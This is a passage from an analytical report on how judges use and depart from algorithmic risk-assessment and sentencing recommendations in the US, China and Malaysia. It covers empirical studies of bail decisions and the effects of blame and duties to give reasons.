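The claim that algorithms could outperform bail judges owes much to a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They estimated that an algorithm could cut jailing by 42% with no rise in crime, or cut crime by up to 24.7% with no rise in jailing. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, "crime" in the simulation mainly meant missed court dates.

The judges had particular trouble with the riskiest defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more defendants at all levels of risk, not only the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people who faced a serious one as dangerous. A model trained only to imitate the judges reduced crime more than the judges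 did, probably because it followed their usual practice more consistently.

In 2024, the economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalyzed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Outcomes improved when an algorithm took over only the decisions where such mistakes occurred. When it took over every decision, the result depended on how one weighed jailing against misconduct.

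Neither study shows whether departures from a recommendation help, because the judges never saw the algorithms' predictions. A judge who has both the prediction and the case file might decide better than the judge or the algorithm alone.

### Departures in a mid-Atlantic city

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether judges improve decisions when they depart from a tool's recommendations. They used 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool added up points for factors such as age and previous arrests to score each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with a 6 on the new-arrest score, about 16% of defendants, and some form of release for everyone else.

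Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which tended to last less than five minutes. The report contained the scores, the recommendation and facts that the tool did not use, such as the details of the charge, the defendant's address and any signs of mental illness. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

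The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. Out of every 1,000 defendants, they detained roughly 100 whom the tool recommended releasing and released roughly 85 whom it recommended detaining. These overrides nearly offset each other, so the judges released almost as many people in total as the tool recommended.

Angelova and colleagues tested whether the exchange helped by comparing each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the benchmark is a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who is stricter than the tool but ranks defendants in the same order will match the benchmark exactly. The comparison therefore measures how well judges identify risky defendants, separately from how much risk they accept.

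The benchmark rule would release some people whom judges actually detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues filled this gap with the help of the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift. The method has three steps:

1. Take all defendants at or below a certain score, and work out what share of them each judge released and how many of those released went on to misbehave.
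2. Draw a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. Because chance decides who gets which judge, this point estimates how the whole group would have behaved if released.
3. Repeat this for other scores, which gives the tool's misconduct rate at each release rate, and compare every judge with it.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool at the same release rate, and 10% did better. On average, departures raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%.

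The study's overall rates, converted into numbers per 1,000 defendants, show how trained judges can do worse than a lottery.

| Who goes free | Released | Later misconduct | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people whom judges actually released | 830 | 132 | 15.9% |
| Everyone whom the tool recommended releasing | 840 | 116 | 13.8% |
| 830 people chosen by lottery | 830 | 122 | 14.7% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 147 | 14.7% |

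If 147 of the 1,000 defendants would have misbehaved on release and 132 did, the judges detained only about 15 of them, or 10%. The judges detained 17% of all defendants, and detaining the same number at random would have included about 25 of the 147. These figures are rough because the 14.7% is an estimate with a margin of error of about 2 points either way.

The method's main weakness is its reliance on the extended line. However, many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line often didn't have to extend far. When Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the tool. Without the random assignment of judges, the data would have been compatible with any figure from 0% to 98%. The result also changed little when they counted only missed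 court dates or only new arrests, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

The study also counts defendants as released only if they left jail. A judge who sets bail that the defendant can't pay therefore appears to have overridden a recommendation to release, even if the judge expected the defendant to pay. Some of the measured mistakes may be misjudgments of defendants' finances more than of their risk.

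### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores. Experience, gender, race, political party and a law degree did not predict performance. Police work was the only background that did, and former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

The difference seems to come from how judges used facts the tool did not have. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's release decisions from the tool's inputs alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their own behavior, so whatever else they considered must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their behavior, which suggests that the additional information mostly added noise to their decisions.

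For example, the weaker judges were too reluctant to release people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little about risk. They also gave too little weight to aggravating factors noted in the report, such as a threat to a victim, which is a much stronger sign of risk. They set money bail more often, while the better judges more often ordered counseling or addiction treatment. In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more importance to race and other demographic factors, while the better judges emphasized mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford.

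Weaker judges also reacted more to striking events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they detained more low-risk people, even though such a case is almost no evidence about the next defendant. A chart in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, shows the weaker judges' release rate down about 12 percentage points two work periods later. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

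The evidence on the better judges is weaker than the evidence that most judges did badly. Because so few judges beat the tool, Angelova and colleagues used a looser definition of "high-skill", which included any judge whose probability of doing worse than the tool was below 90%. Some of these judges probably did worse than the tool, but less clearly than the rest. The differences between the groups are therefore only suggestive of what good judgment involves, as Angelova and colleagues acknowledge.

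### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

The first randomized trial of a modern risk tool with real judges tested the Public Safety Assessment, which Kentucky now uses, in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival and staff calculated scores for all of them, but the judge saw the scores and recommendation only if the case number was even (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job and family.

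The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets defendants go home on a written promise to return. The published analyses cover 1,891 first arrests from the early part of the trial, about 40% of the cases enrolled.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) report in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that judges' decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they had not seen it and in 75.5% when they had. Judges who saw the recommendation therefore departed from it in about 25% of cases, and most of that disagreement would have occurred even if they had not seen it. The departure rate of about 30% often quoted from this trial comes from the cases in which judges had not seen the recommendation.

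As in the mid-Atlantic city, judges rejected harsh recommendations far more often than lenient ones. When they saw a recommendation for cash bail, they gave a signature bond 48% of the time, but when they saw a recommendation for a signature bond, they imposed cash bail only 11% of the time. The high override rates in Kentucky and Virginia came from lenient recommendations, so they didn't show whether judges would also resist recommendations to detain. The results here and in the mid-Atlantic city suggest that they often would.

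To see whether the recommendations reduced errors, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds. One is a signature bond for someone who then gets arrested again. The other is needless bail, for someone who would have stayed out of trouble with a signature bond. Nobody can observe needless bail directly, but random assignment makes it possible to measure the *change* in it. The share of people who would stay out of trouble should be the same in both groups, and each of them gets either a signature bond or cash bail. So

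change in needless bail = −(change in correct signature bonds).

In the 2020 version of the data, 52.4% of defendants in the group without recommendations (494 of 943) got a signature bond and had no new arrest, compared with 53.1% (503 of 948) in the group with recommendations. Needless bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points. Signature bonds followed by a new arrest fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. The combined improvement of less than 2 points could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change in either kind of error when they used updated data and adjusted for defendants' characteristics.

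The paper describes its estimates as relatively precise, but the trial could easily have missed a small benefit. A simple comparison of the raw counts has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The recommendations raised agreement by only 5.6 points, so even if all of those changed decisions had corrected mistakes, the improvement would have fallen within that margin. The trial is good evidence that the tool changed little, but it is not good evidence that the changes were useless.

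Imai and colleagues also report evidence, though only suggestive, that the recommendations made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom the tool rated as risky.

### Would the tool have done better alone?

No court in the trial let the tool decide, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results it could have had, given what they knew about the defendants. Even in the best case, it would have imposed needless bail substantially more often than the judges did. They found no clear difference in the number of people who would have been released and then arrested again.

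Whether this makes the tool less accurate overall depends on how bad each error is. For new arrests of any kind, the judges were clearly better only if a needless bail order counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. For violent crime, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) put this threshold at 0.35 in a longer version of the article under the same title, so the judges were clearly better even for someone who considers a bad release more than twice as harmful as needless bail. One reason is that only about 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, so nearly every additional bail order was unnecessary by that standard. The tool was not clearly better under any weighting the researchers tried.

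The researchers also asked Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, to decide the same cases, and it too was harsher than the judges. Llama 3 is far weaker than current models, but it also had only the tool's inputs, without the police account or anything the lawyers said. A better model given the same inputs would lack that information too.

### How both results can be true

The two studies covered different tools and courts, and the Wisconsin researchers did not rank individual judges. Dane County's judges may have been better at deciding when to depart from the recommendations. But the results could differ even if the judges and tools had been equally good, because the studies used different benchmarks.

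| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The city's own points system | Public Safety Assessment |
| Judges saw the tool's output | In every case | In even-numbered cases |
| Benchmark for judges | The tool at each judge's own release rate | The tool's actual recommendations, and judges without the tool |
| What counts as an error | Misconduct by people who were released | Needless bail, and releases followed by misconduct |
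| Result | About 90% of judges worse than the tool | Tool harsher than judges, and little effect on their errors |

Whether judges' departures appear to improve decisions depends most on the choice of benchmark. The tool in Dane County recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judges imposed it on 25%. Much of the tool's poor performance may therefore come from the strict cut-off that people chose for it rather than from a poor ranking of defendants.

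Suppose that 25 out of 100 defendants would be arrested again, and that a tool ranks all 100 perfectly by risk but recommends bail for the riskiest 50. It makes 25 errors, all of them needless bail orders. A judge who imposes bail on 25 people and is right about 15 of them makes only 20 errors: 10 needless bail orders and 10 failures to impose bail on people who would be arrested again. But if the tool also recommended bail for only 25 people, it would make no errors. The Wisconsin method would favor the judge and the mid-Atlantic method would favor the tool, and both results would be correct. An override can therefore improve decisions by correcting a badly chosen cut-off, even when the judge is worse than the tool at ranking defendants by risk. A court could get much of the same benefit by changing the cut-off.

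### Limiting discretion by past performance

If the mid-Atlantic results are right, most judges make worse decisions when they override the tool, though some make better ones. Angelova and colleagues estimate that a rule letting the tool choose whom to release, while keeping each judge's release rate the same, would prevent about 300 offenses a year in that city. This rule would also stop the judges who do better than the tool from overriding it. The researchers conclude that no single policy on human oversight suits every court, and they ask how courts might constrain the least skilled judges when training does not help.

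Courts could let judges override the tool only if their record justifies it. This idea has some support because judges' performance was fairly stable. If a judge's released defendants had a misconduct rate 1 point higher than the tool's in the first half of the judge's cases, the rate was still about 0.7 points higher, on average, in the second half.

However, the data are much better for judging the group than for judging any one member of it. The average judge in the study handled about 610 cases in three and a half years and released about 500 people. At a misconduct rate of 16%, chance alone could move that judge's result by about 3 percentage points in either direction. The average shortfall was 2.4 points, so several years of cases might not be enough to tell a typical weak judge from a good one. Angelova and colleagues accept that their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify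 individual judges reliably.

A judge who lost the right to override the tool's recommendations would have trouble regaining it, because the judge could no longer build a record of good departures. The court could ask such judges to note what they would have decided, but it still would not learn how people detained on the tool's recommendation would have behaved if released.

A more basic objection is the threat to judicial independence. Someone would have to choose the measure of performance, collect the data and decide who falls short. If a ministry did this, it could take powers from judges whose decisions it dislikes. CEPEJ's 2025 guidelines reject any pressure on judges to follow generative AI, and France's ban on comparing judges by name could make the necessary research a crime. In the EU, requiring judges to follow the tool would also fall under the ban on solely automated decisions,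 unless a law authorized this with suitable safeguards. A scheme run by senior judges, with the results kept private and used only to train judges, would raise fewer of these concerns.

Equal treatment is harder to assess. Under a performance rule, the court's rota would send one defendant to a judge who could take her mental illness into account, and another with the same illness to a judge who had to follow the score. But the rota already makes a large difference. Release rates among the judges in the mid-Atlantic city ranged from about 70% to over 95%, even though defendants were assigned to them by chance. A performance rule might reduce this inequality in outcomes but create a new inequality in who gets individual consideration. A right to have a second judge review the decision could reduce the new inequality, though the review would take time.

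Rambachan's results suggest an alternative to ranking judges. A court could identify the types of case in which judges as a group make mistakes, and require a second opinion or a stronger justification for departures in those cases. The same rule would apply to every judge, and the data would be less noisy because they would come from the whole court.

Courts could also change what judges see. The mid-Atlantic city's report listed the defendant's race and address, although the tool did not use race, and weaker judges gave too much weight to demographic factors and out-of-state addresses. Leaving race and address out of the report would cost little and take no power away from anyone. Angelova and colleagues also suggest training judges, for instance to consider what defendants can afford before setting bail. None of these studies tested either measure.

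### What the error counts leave out

All these comparisons treat a good decision as one that correctly predicts a missed hearing or an arrest. But an arrest is an imperfect sign of crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that many crimes go unreported and that recorded crime depends partly on police resources. Two people who behave identically may have different arrest records because one lives in a more heavily policed area, so a tool built on such records can predict an arrest correctly and still misjudge the person's behavior. Missed court dates are less open to this problem, and most of the mid-Atlantic judges were worse than the tool at predicting those too.

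A decision can also count as correct without preventing misconduct. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct if the person would have been arrested again after a signature bond, but many people pay their bail and go home. In the 2020 data, 23% of those given cash bail were arrested again anyway. These people paid money or spent time in jail, and the "correct" decision did not prevent the arrest. A judge who ordered addiction treatment instead might have done more good, but the calculation would not measure that benefit.

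Even in bail decisions, the harm of detention varies. A week in jail may make one defendant lose a job and do little harm to another, and neither study adjusts its count of errors for this. Outside bail, the law lets judges consider much more, including how much someone is to blame, which may explain why Virginia's judges were lenient towards young offenders. Accuracy figures can show how much additional reoffending such leniency risks, but not whether it is worth that risk.

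## How duties to give reasons, defaults and blame affect departures

A judge who thinks a recommendation is wrong may still follow it if refusing brings more work or risk than accepting. Refusing could require a written explanation, or lead to an awkward talk with a superior or a news story about a released defendant who committed a crime. The judge keeps the formal right to refuse, but these burdens can make the recommended outcome a default, the option that a busy or cautious judge takes unless there is a strong reason not to.

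### What the recommendation added in Kentucky

Kentucky's 2011 law gives the cleanest evidence of this, because it added a recommendation to risk levels that judges could already hear. Albright used about 131,000 bail decisions to measure the effect in two ways.

Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got the new recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who didn't. Before the law, judges did not require money bail from 31% of the low- and moderate-risk defendants. Afterward, that share rose by about 15 percentage points, or roughly half, relative to the high-risk group.

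The other comparison was between defendants just below and just above the 14-point cut-off. After the law took effect, those below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Part of this gap had other causes, since people below the cut-off were also labelled "moderate" instead of "high", and fewer of them had felony convictions. But these differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, compared with a base rate of 16%.

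The law also required pretrial officers to report the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. After correcting for this, the effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30 to 40%. Albright also looked at people who faced only misdemeanor charges and had no risk factors. Judges could tell largely without a tool that these defendants were low risk, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 points, from 66%. The main weakness is that the period before the law was less than three months, so the estimate of the earlier gap at the cut-off is rough.

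Albright's explanation is blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to the legislature that wrote it. In a simplified form of Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when

chance of detention × cost of detention < chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct.

Suppose that half of the people who get money bail stay in jail, and that the judge counts each detention as 10 points of harm to their own reputation and the blame for a release that leads to misconduct as 50. Money bail then has an expected harm of 0.5 × 10 = 5 points, so the judge requires it from anyone whose risk of misconduct is above 5 / 50 = 10%. If a recommendation to release halves the blame to 25, the threshold rises to 20%. The judge now releases a defendant with a 15% risk without money bail, although the judge's estimate of that risk hasn't changed.

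The results fit this model, but they also fit other explanations. The same law stated what the legislature wanted and required judges to give a reason for refusing. Some judges may have complied out of respect for the legislature, or to keep the phone call short. Albright's comparisons can't separate these motives from fear of blame, because the legal changes that could have prompted them all took effect on the same day and applied to the same defendants.

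Some evidence comes from the opposite change, removing recommendations. Albright cites a 2024 study by David Hausman, who found that release rates fell by 50% after US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed release recommendations from its risk tool. But the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the missing recommendation.

### Who gets blamed for a departure

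Judges' accounts support the blame explanation. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges who handled bail in four large American courts. One said that when a victim wanted the defendant locked up, he sometimes justified a different decision by saying that the statute and the score guided him. Another described seeing a news story about someone who was released and then hurt a person, and thinking that it could have been any of the judges. Judges in one county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid decisions that would put them in it the next day.

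Judges risk more blame for departing from a score to be lenient than to be harsh. Esthappan found that judges face no political consequences for being harsher than the score suggests. When a low score was inconvenient, they would say "despite" the score, add a brief remark about the case and move on. A judge who releases someone despite a high score can be criticised both for a later crime and for ignoring the warning. Albright gives the example of a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal over the low bail of a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment.

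On this account, a recommendation to detain should be harder to refuse than a recommendation to release. If a recommendation to detain raised the blame in the example above from 50 to 100, the judge would release only people with a risk below 5%.

The bail data don't fit this prediction very well. In both the mid-Atlantic city and Dane County, judges rejected harsh recommendations far more often than lenient ones. They might have released even more people if the tools had not recommended otherwise, and the tools may have recommended detention or cash bail too often. But fear of blame did not stop judges from rejecting harsh recommendations. Esthappan's interviews show that judges think about blame, but the interviews don't measure how many decisions it changes.

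### Following freely and departing with reasons

Many American rules let judges follow a recommendation without comment but require them to explain a departure. The effect of this requirement depends on what counts as an explanation. Kentucky accepted a couple of words over the phone, and the typical judge there still overrode most of the lenient recommendations.

New Jersey requires more, since the provision in LegalFix's *Section 2A:162-23* (2014) makes a court that departs from the risk assessment's recommendation when setting release terms explain why in the release document. The law took effect in January 2017, and within months the Supreme Court of New Jersey enforced this duty in *State v. Baker* (2017). A trial court had departed from a recommendation to detain without giving written reasons, and the Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial court to write them. Another section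 of the law requires written reasons for detention orders too. A judge therefore has the least to write when releasing a defendant on the recommended terms.

A duty to explain a departure can become a presumption that the recommendation is right. In State v. C.W. (Sabatino, 2017), a three-judge appeals panel held that a recommendation to detain does not create a presumption against release. If it did, the defendant would have to prove the recommendation wrong before the judge could refuse it.

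### Federal sentencing before and after Booker

The longest American experience with calculated recommendations comes from the federal sentencing guidelines. They involve no AI, but they show what happens when a binding calculation becomes advisory, as this one did in 2005. Since 1987, federal judges have worked out an offense level from 1 to 43 and a criminal history category from I to VI, which a table converts into a range of months. Before 2005, a judge had to sentence within that range unless the case had an aggravating or mitigating feature that the guidelines did not adequately cover.

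In United States v. Booker (2005), a jury had convicted Freddie Booker of a crack cocaine offense for which the guidelines allowed at most 262 months, or just under 22 years. The judge then found that he had dealt in more of the drug and had obstructed justice. These findings raised the minimum to 30 years, and the judge imposed that sentence. The Supreme Court held that this mandatory system violated Booker's right to a jury trial, because facts that no jury had found increased the punishment the law allowed. As a remedy, the Court made the guidelines advisory.

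Judges must still calculate the range correctly and consider it before they choose a sentence. In Gall v. United States (2007), the Supreme Court held that a large departure needs a more significant justification than a small one. Appeals courts may presume a sentence inside the range is reasonable, but may not presume one outside it is unreasonable. The statute requires judges to give reasons for every sentence. A brief explanation can be enough for a sentence inside the range, but a judge who leaves the range must give specific reasons in writing. Judges may also reject a guideline because they think its policy is wrong, which the Court confirmed in Kimbrough v. United States (2007), a case about punishing crack offenses more harshly than powder cocaine offenses.

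Making the guidelines advisory in Booker led to more sentences outside the range. The US Sentencing Commission's figures show that the share inside it fell from about 70% just before the decision to less than 50% a decade later, although prosecutors had requested many of the lower sentences. The range has still kept much of its influence, and Albright notes that even miscalculated ranges have affected sentences.

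The Supreme Court acknowledged this influence in Peugh v. United States (2013). When Peugh committed bank fraud, the guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months. By the time of his sentencing, a newer edition recommended 70 to 87, and he got 70. The Court held that using the harsher edition violated the Constitution's ban on retroactive punishment. It rejected the government's argument that advice could not increase a punishment retroactively because the judge was free to ignore it. The Court reasoned that the range is the starting point that anchors the judge's decision, so raising it was enough to create a significant risk of a longer sentence.

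### Judges who follow recommendations more often

If having to give reasons and the risk of blame push judges to follow recommendations, it matters whether defendants and the public would benefit when they do. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) examined this for the research institute RAND in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*. According to APPR's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2024*, they studied hearings from 2017 to 2019 at Pittsburgh's municipal court, where judges received cases at random.

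When the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. The judges who followed it most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the tool more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that stricter judges could follow more of the recommendations to release without harming public safety.

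"More often" here describes a difference between judges, not a rise over time caused by a new rule or training. A judge's age, previous occupation and area helped predict how often that judge followed the tool, but nothing the researchers observed explained half of the variation. Judges who departed from the tool's recommendations tended to give criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more weight than the tool did.

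This design makes it hard to tell what effect the recommendations had, because a judge who released everyone without looking at the tool would still follow 100% of its recommendations to release. Random assignment makes the study good evidence about what happens when a defendant gets a more lenient judge. It is weaker evidence that pressing a strict judge to comply would have the same result, because that judge might release different defendants from those a lenient judge would release.

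Blame is a concern in the same county. CBS News' *Reviewing the arraignment decisions of Allegheny County district judges* describes a district judge who lost the job of hearing arraignments after releasing several people without cash bail. Those people missed their hearings, and police later arrested one of them over a fatal stabbing. The report doesn't mention what the county's tool had recommended in these cases, so it doesn't show whether following a recommendation would have protected the judge. But such a case gives other judges reason to be cautious, even if most of the people they release cause no trouble.

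### Warnings and supervision in Chinese courts

In the United States, a judge's reasons for departing from a recommendation go mostly to the parties and the appeal courts. In some Chinese courts, they reportedly go to the judge's superiors before the ruling comes out.

In China, a December 2022 guideline from the Supreme People's Court requires that judges always make the rulings, according to China Daily's *Chinese courts must implement AI system by 2025*. In March 2026 the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026). These statements make judges responsible for rulings but don't establish how freely they can depart from the software's recommendations. The 2022 guideline itself allows courts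 to use AI results as a supplementary reference when they supervise and manage judges.

Du, writing for the website China Justice Observer, describes a rule requiring judges to search for similar cases before they decide, so that like cases get like results. The Diplomat reported in January 2019 that many local courts were developing software to send judges such cases automatically. Some were also trying to build an "abnormal judgment warning" for rulings that differed significantly from earlier ones.

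Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, uses fieldwork and documents to describe how these systems now work. Software warns the judge when a draft ruling diverges from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, and some platforms propose a correction. The judge must then justify the difference to the court's leadership before going ahead. Court authorities often decide internally what counts as a similar case. Luo concludes that this amounts to a presumption against independent reasoning.

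This arrangement is close to the risk described in CEPEJ's 2018 study. Luo's account is independent of the courts, but it is qualitative and doesn't show how often warnings appear, how often judges yield to them, or how leaders respond to a good explanation. Practice probably varies, since local courts developed many of their own systems.

Prosecutors in Shanghai use a system called "206" that recommends sentences on the basis of past verdicts and more than 50 variables. In *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, Wu and Lin (2026) used data from the city's prosecution service to compare sentences that prosecutors proposed with and without the system's help. Judges departed less often from those proposed with it, accepting 75.8% of them compared with 65.6% of the others.

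The difference could arise even if judges did not defer to the system. The system learned from earlier verdicts, so it may help prosecutors predict what a judge would have decided anyway. Prosecutors may also have used it more in straightforward cases. Wu and Lin report much clearer signs that the system influenced prosecutors, who found it very difficult to move away from a number once they had seen it. Wu and Lin also worry that an official who made a mistake could blame the algorithm or its developer.

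A recommendation can affect a case before it reaches the judge. Prosecutors may show a defendant the system's forecast of a three-to-five-year prison sentence and offer to ask for the lower end in return for a guilty plea. Defense lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that prosecutors are using it, so they can hardly argue that the judge should depart from its recommendation.

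The case for these systems is that China's courts handle millions of cases a year and that litigants want similar cases to end similarly. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) links the courts' adoption of AI to these pressures and to the government's wish to strengthen the judiciary's legitimacy. Wu and Lin found that cases with AI assistance took 23% less time, and that the system appeared to reduce arbitrary detention. A warning could also catch mistakes, such as a sentence of 30 months typed as 300, but it would do this just as well if only the judge saw it. Reporting departures to court leaders adds supervision, which is useful against corruption or carelessness but also affects judges who have good reasons to disagree.

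### The sentencing tool in Malaysia

Courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak have used an AI sentencing tool since February 2020, apparently with much less supervision of departures from its recommendations. Malaysia told the UN's human rights office that the tool was a "non-binding guideline for judges", according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026). GovInsider's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing* also quotes a senior judge stressing that the recommendation does not bind the court. The Star's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022) reports that the federal authorities said such tools "can improve the quality of judgment".

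In the version that courts in Peninsular Malaysia began adopting in 2021, the judge or magistrate enters details such as the offender's age, occupation, marital status and criminal record, and the quantity of any drugs. The tool then proposes a sentencing range based on past sentences in Sabah and Sarawak.

The only figure on how often courts follow the tool comes from the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank. SoyaCincau's *AI is already being tested in Malaysian courts* (2022) reports the institute's finding that judges followed the recommendation in a third of cases, all of which involved rape or drug possession. This would put the override rate at about two-thirds, similar to that of the median judge in Kentucky. However, the figure is second-hand, dates from the tool's early years and doesn't show how far the other sentences were from the recommendation.

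The tool's first cases show why that distance matters. It recommended 10 months in prison for a man with 0.01 grams of methamphetamine, and the magistrate imposed 12 to deter others. The same day, the magistrate followed a 9-month recommendation in another case, according to SoyaCincau (2020). The 12-month sentence counts as a departure, but the tool may still have shaped it. The weight on the advice would be (12 − 24) / (10 − 24), or about 0.86, if the magistrate had first been inclined to impose 24 months, but 0 if the magistrate had 12 months in mind all along.

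The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that the High Court reduced the 12-month sentence on appeal without explaining why. In a 2025 case, a man with 0.07 grams argued that his 10-month sentence, which the tool had recommended, was excessive. The High Court upheld it because the magistrate had considered the relevant factors and applied the right principles. The magistrate who departed from the tool's recommendation had to justify the extra two months, whereas the one who followed it needed only ordinary sentencing reasons. In another case, a Kuala Lumpur magistrate imposed a fine of 1,800 ringgit when the tool had suggested 800 to 1,000. Both reported departures were upwards, though two cases can't establish a pattern.

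Hamid Ismail, the defense lawyer in the first case, told MalaysiaNow (2022) that the AI "acts like a senior judge" and that young magistrates may defer to it. He also expected many lawyers not to appeal. The institute's figure suggests that most magistrates felt free to disagree, but experienced and new magistrates could differ in ways an average doesn't show. The effect of seniority would be worth studying because magistrates hear many of the minor cases for which courts are most likely to use such tools.

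### Whether judges should also explain why they follow

These systems differ in what a judge must do to depart and in who reads the explanation.

| System | To depart, the judge must | Who receives the reasons | To follow, the judge must |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky from 2011 | Say a few words by phone | A pretrial officer | Give no reasons |
| New Jersey release orders | Explain the departure in writing | The parties and appeal courts | Give no reasons about the recommendation |
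| US federal guidelines since Booker | Give specific reasons in court and in writing | The parties, appeal courts and the Sentencing Commission | Give reasons, which can be brief |
| Chinese deviation warnings, as Luo describes them | Justify the difference before ruling | The court's leadership | Give no reasons to the leadership |
| Malaysian sentencing tool | Give ordinary sentencing reasons | The parties and appeal courts | Give ordinary sentencing reasons |

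There are good arguments for making judges explain departures. A judge who has to write down a reason may notice that it is weak, such as an out-of-state address, or that there isn't one. The defendant or the prosecutor can challenge a written reason on appeal. Reasons can also help improve the tool. Zottola, Massey and colleagues suggest in *Empirical Evidence* (2025) that judges briefly explain and record their overrides, so that courts can review the recommendations attached to each score. Esthappan watched a judge detain a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with a high-capacity magazine, which the score did not include. If many judges gave that reason, the court could consider adding weapons to the tool.

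The argument against a duty to give reasons is that it makes every departure harder, including the good ones. Suppose a judge disagrees with a tool in 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 60 of them. Overriding all 100 recommendations produces 20 more correct decisions than following the tool (60 − 40). Now suppose the paperwork makes the judge give up 30 of these overrides.

- If the judge drops the 30 at random, 42 good and 28 bad overrides remain, and the gain falls to 14.
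- If writing out the reasons exposes weak ones, so that 25 of the 30 were mistakes, 55 good and 15 bad overrides remain, and the gain rises to 40.

The effect of a duty to give reasons depends on whether it makes judges think more carefully or only tires them. A tired judge at the end of a long list may drop an override even if it is right. But in a court where most overrides are mistakes, as Angelova and colleagues found in the mid-Atlantic city, even a duty that discouraged overrides indiscriminately would help. If the judge were right in only 40 of the 100 cases, dropping 30 overrides at random would cut the net loss from 20 to 14.

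CEPEJ's 2025 guidelines on generative AI oppose any special duty to explain departures, whereas New Jersey's rule imposes one. Who wrote the recommendation may explain part of the difference. An elected legislature wrote Kentucky's, so it is reasonable to ask a judge who disagrees to explain why, but a language model's suggestion lacks that authority.

A court that requires reasons only for departures also learns where judges think the tool goes wrong, but nothing about the bad recommendations they accepted. Requiring reasons for following recommendations as well would remove the incentive to comply and create a record of both kinds of decision. In a court with 40 bail cases a day, one extra minute for each would take 40 minutes, mostly on cases that nobody disputes. Requiring reasons for following only when a party has objected to the recommendation would take less time.

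Such reasons could easily become formulaic. Judges opened most of the hearings Esthappan observed by announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. An announcement like that gives no reason specific to the defendant. Reasons for departing can be just as empty, as the brief "despite the score" remarks show. A more useful rule would require the judge to name the facts that decided the case and answer the losing side's main argument, whichever way the decision went. None of the studies described here tested a duty to explain why a recommendation was followed.

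Wu and Lin propose instead that judges form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. If judges also recorded that opinion, the court could see when the recommendation had changed it, without requiring a statement of reasons in every case. But the note would be damaging evidence against a judge who wrote "detain" and then followed a recommendation to release a defendant who went on to commit a crime. Judges who expected their superiors or the press to see these notes would have a reason to write whatever they thought the tool would recommend.

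## What wrong advice does to judgment and which safeguards help

A judge's right to refuse a recommendation matters most when the recommendation is wrong. Bail records rarely show which ones were wrong, so researchers have studied real sentencing recommendations that contained arithmetic mistakes and have knowingly given volunteers wrong advice.

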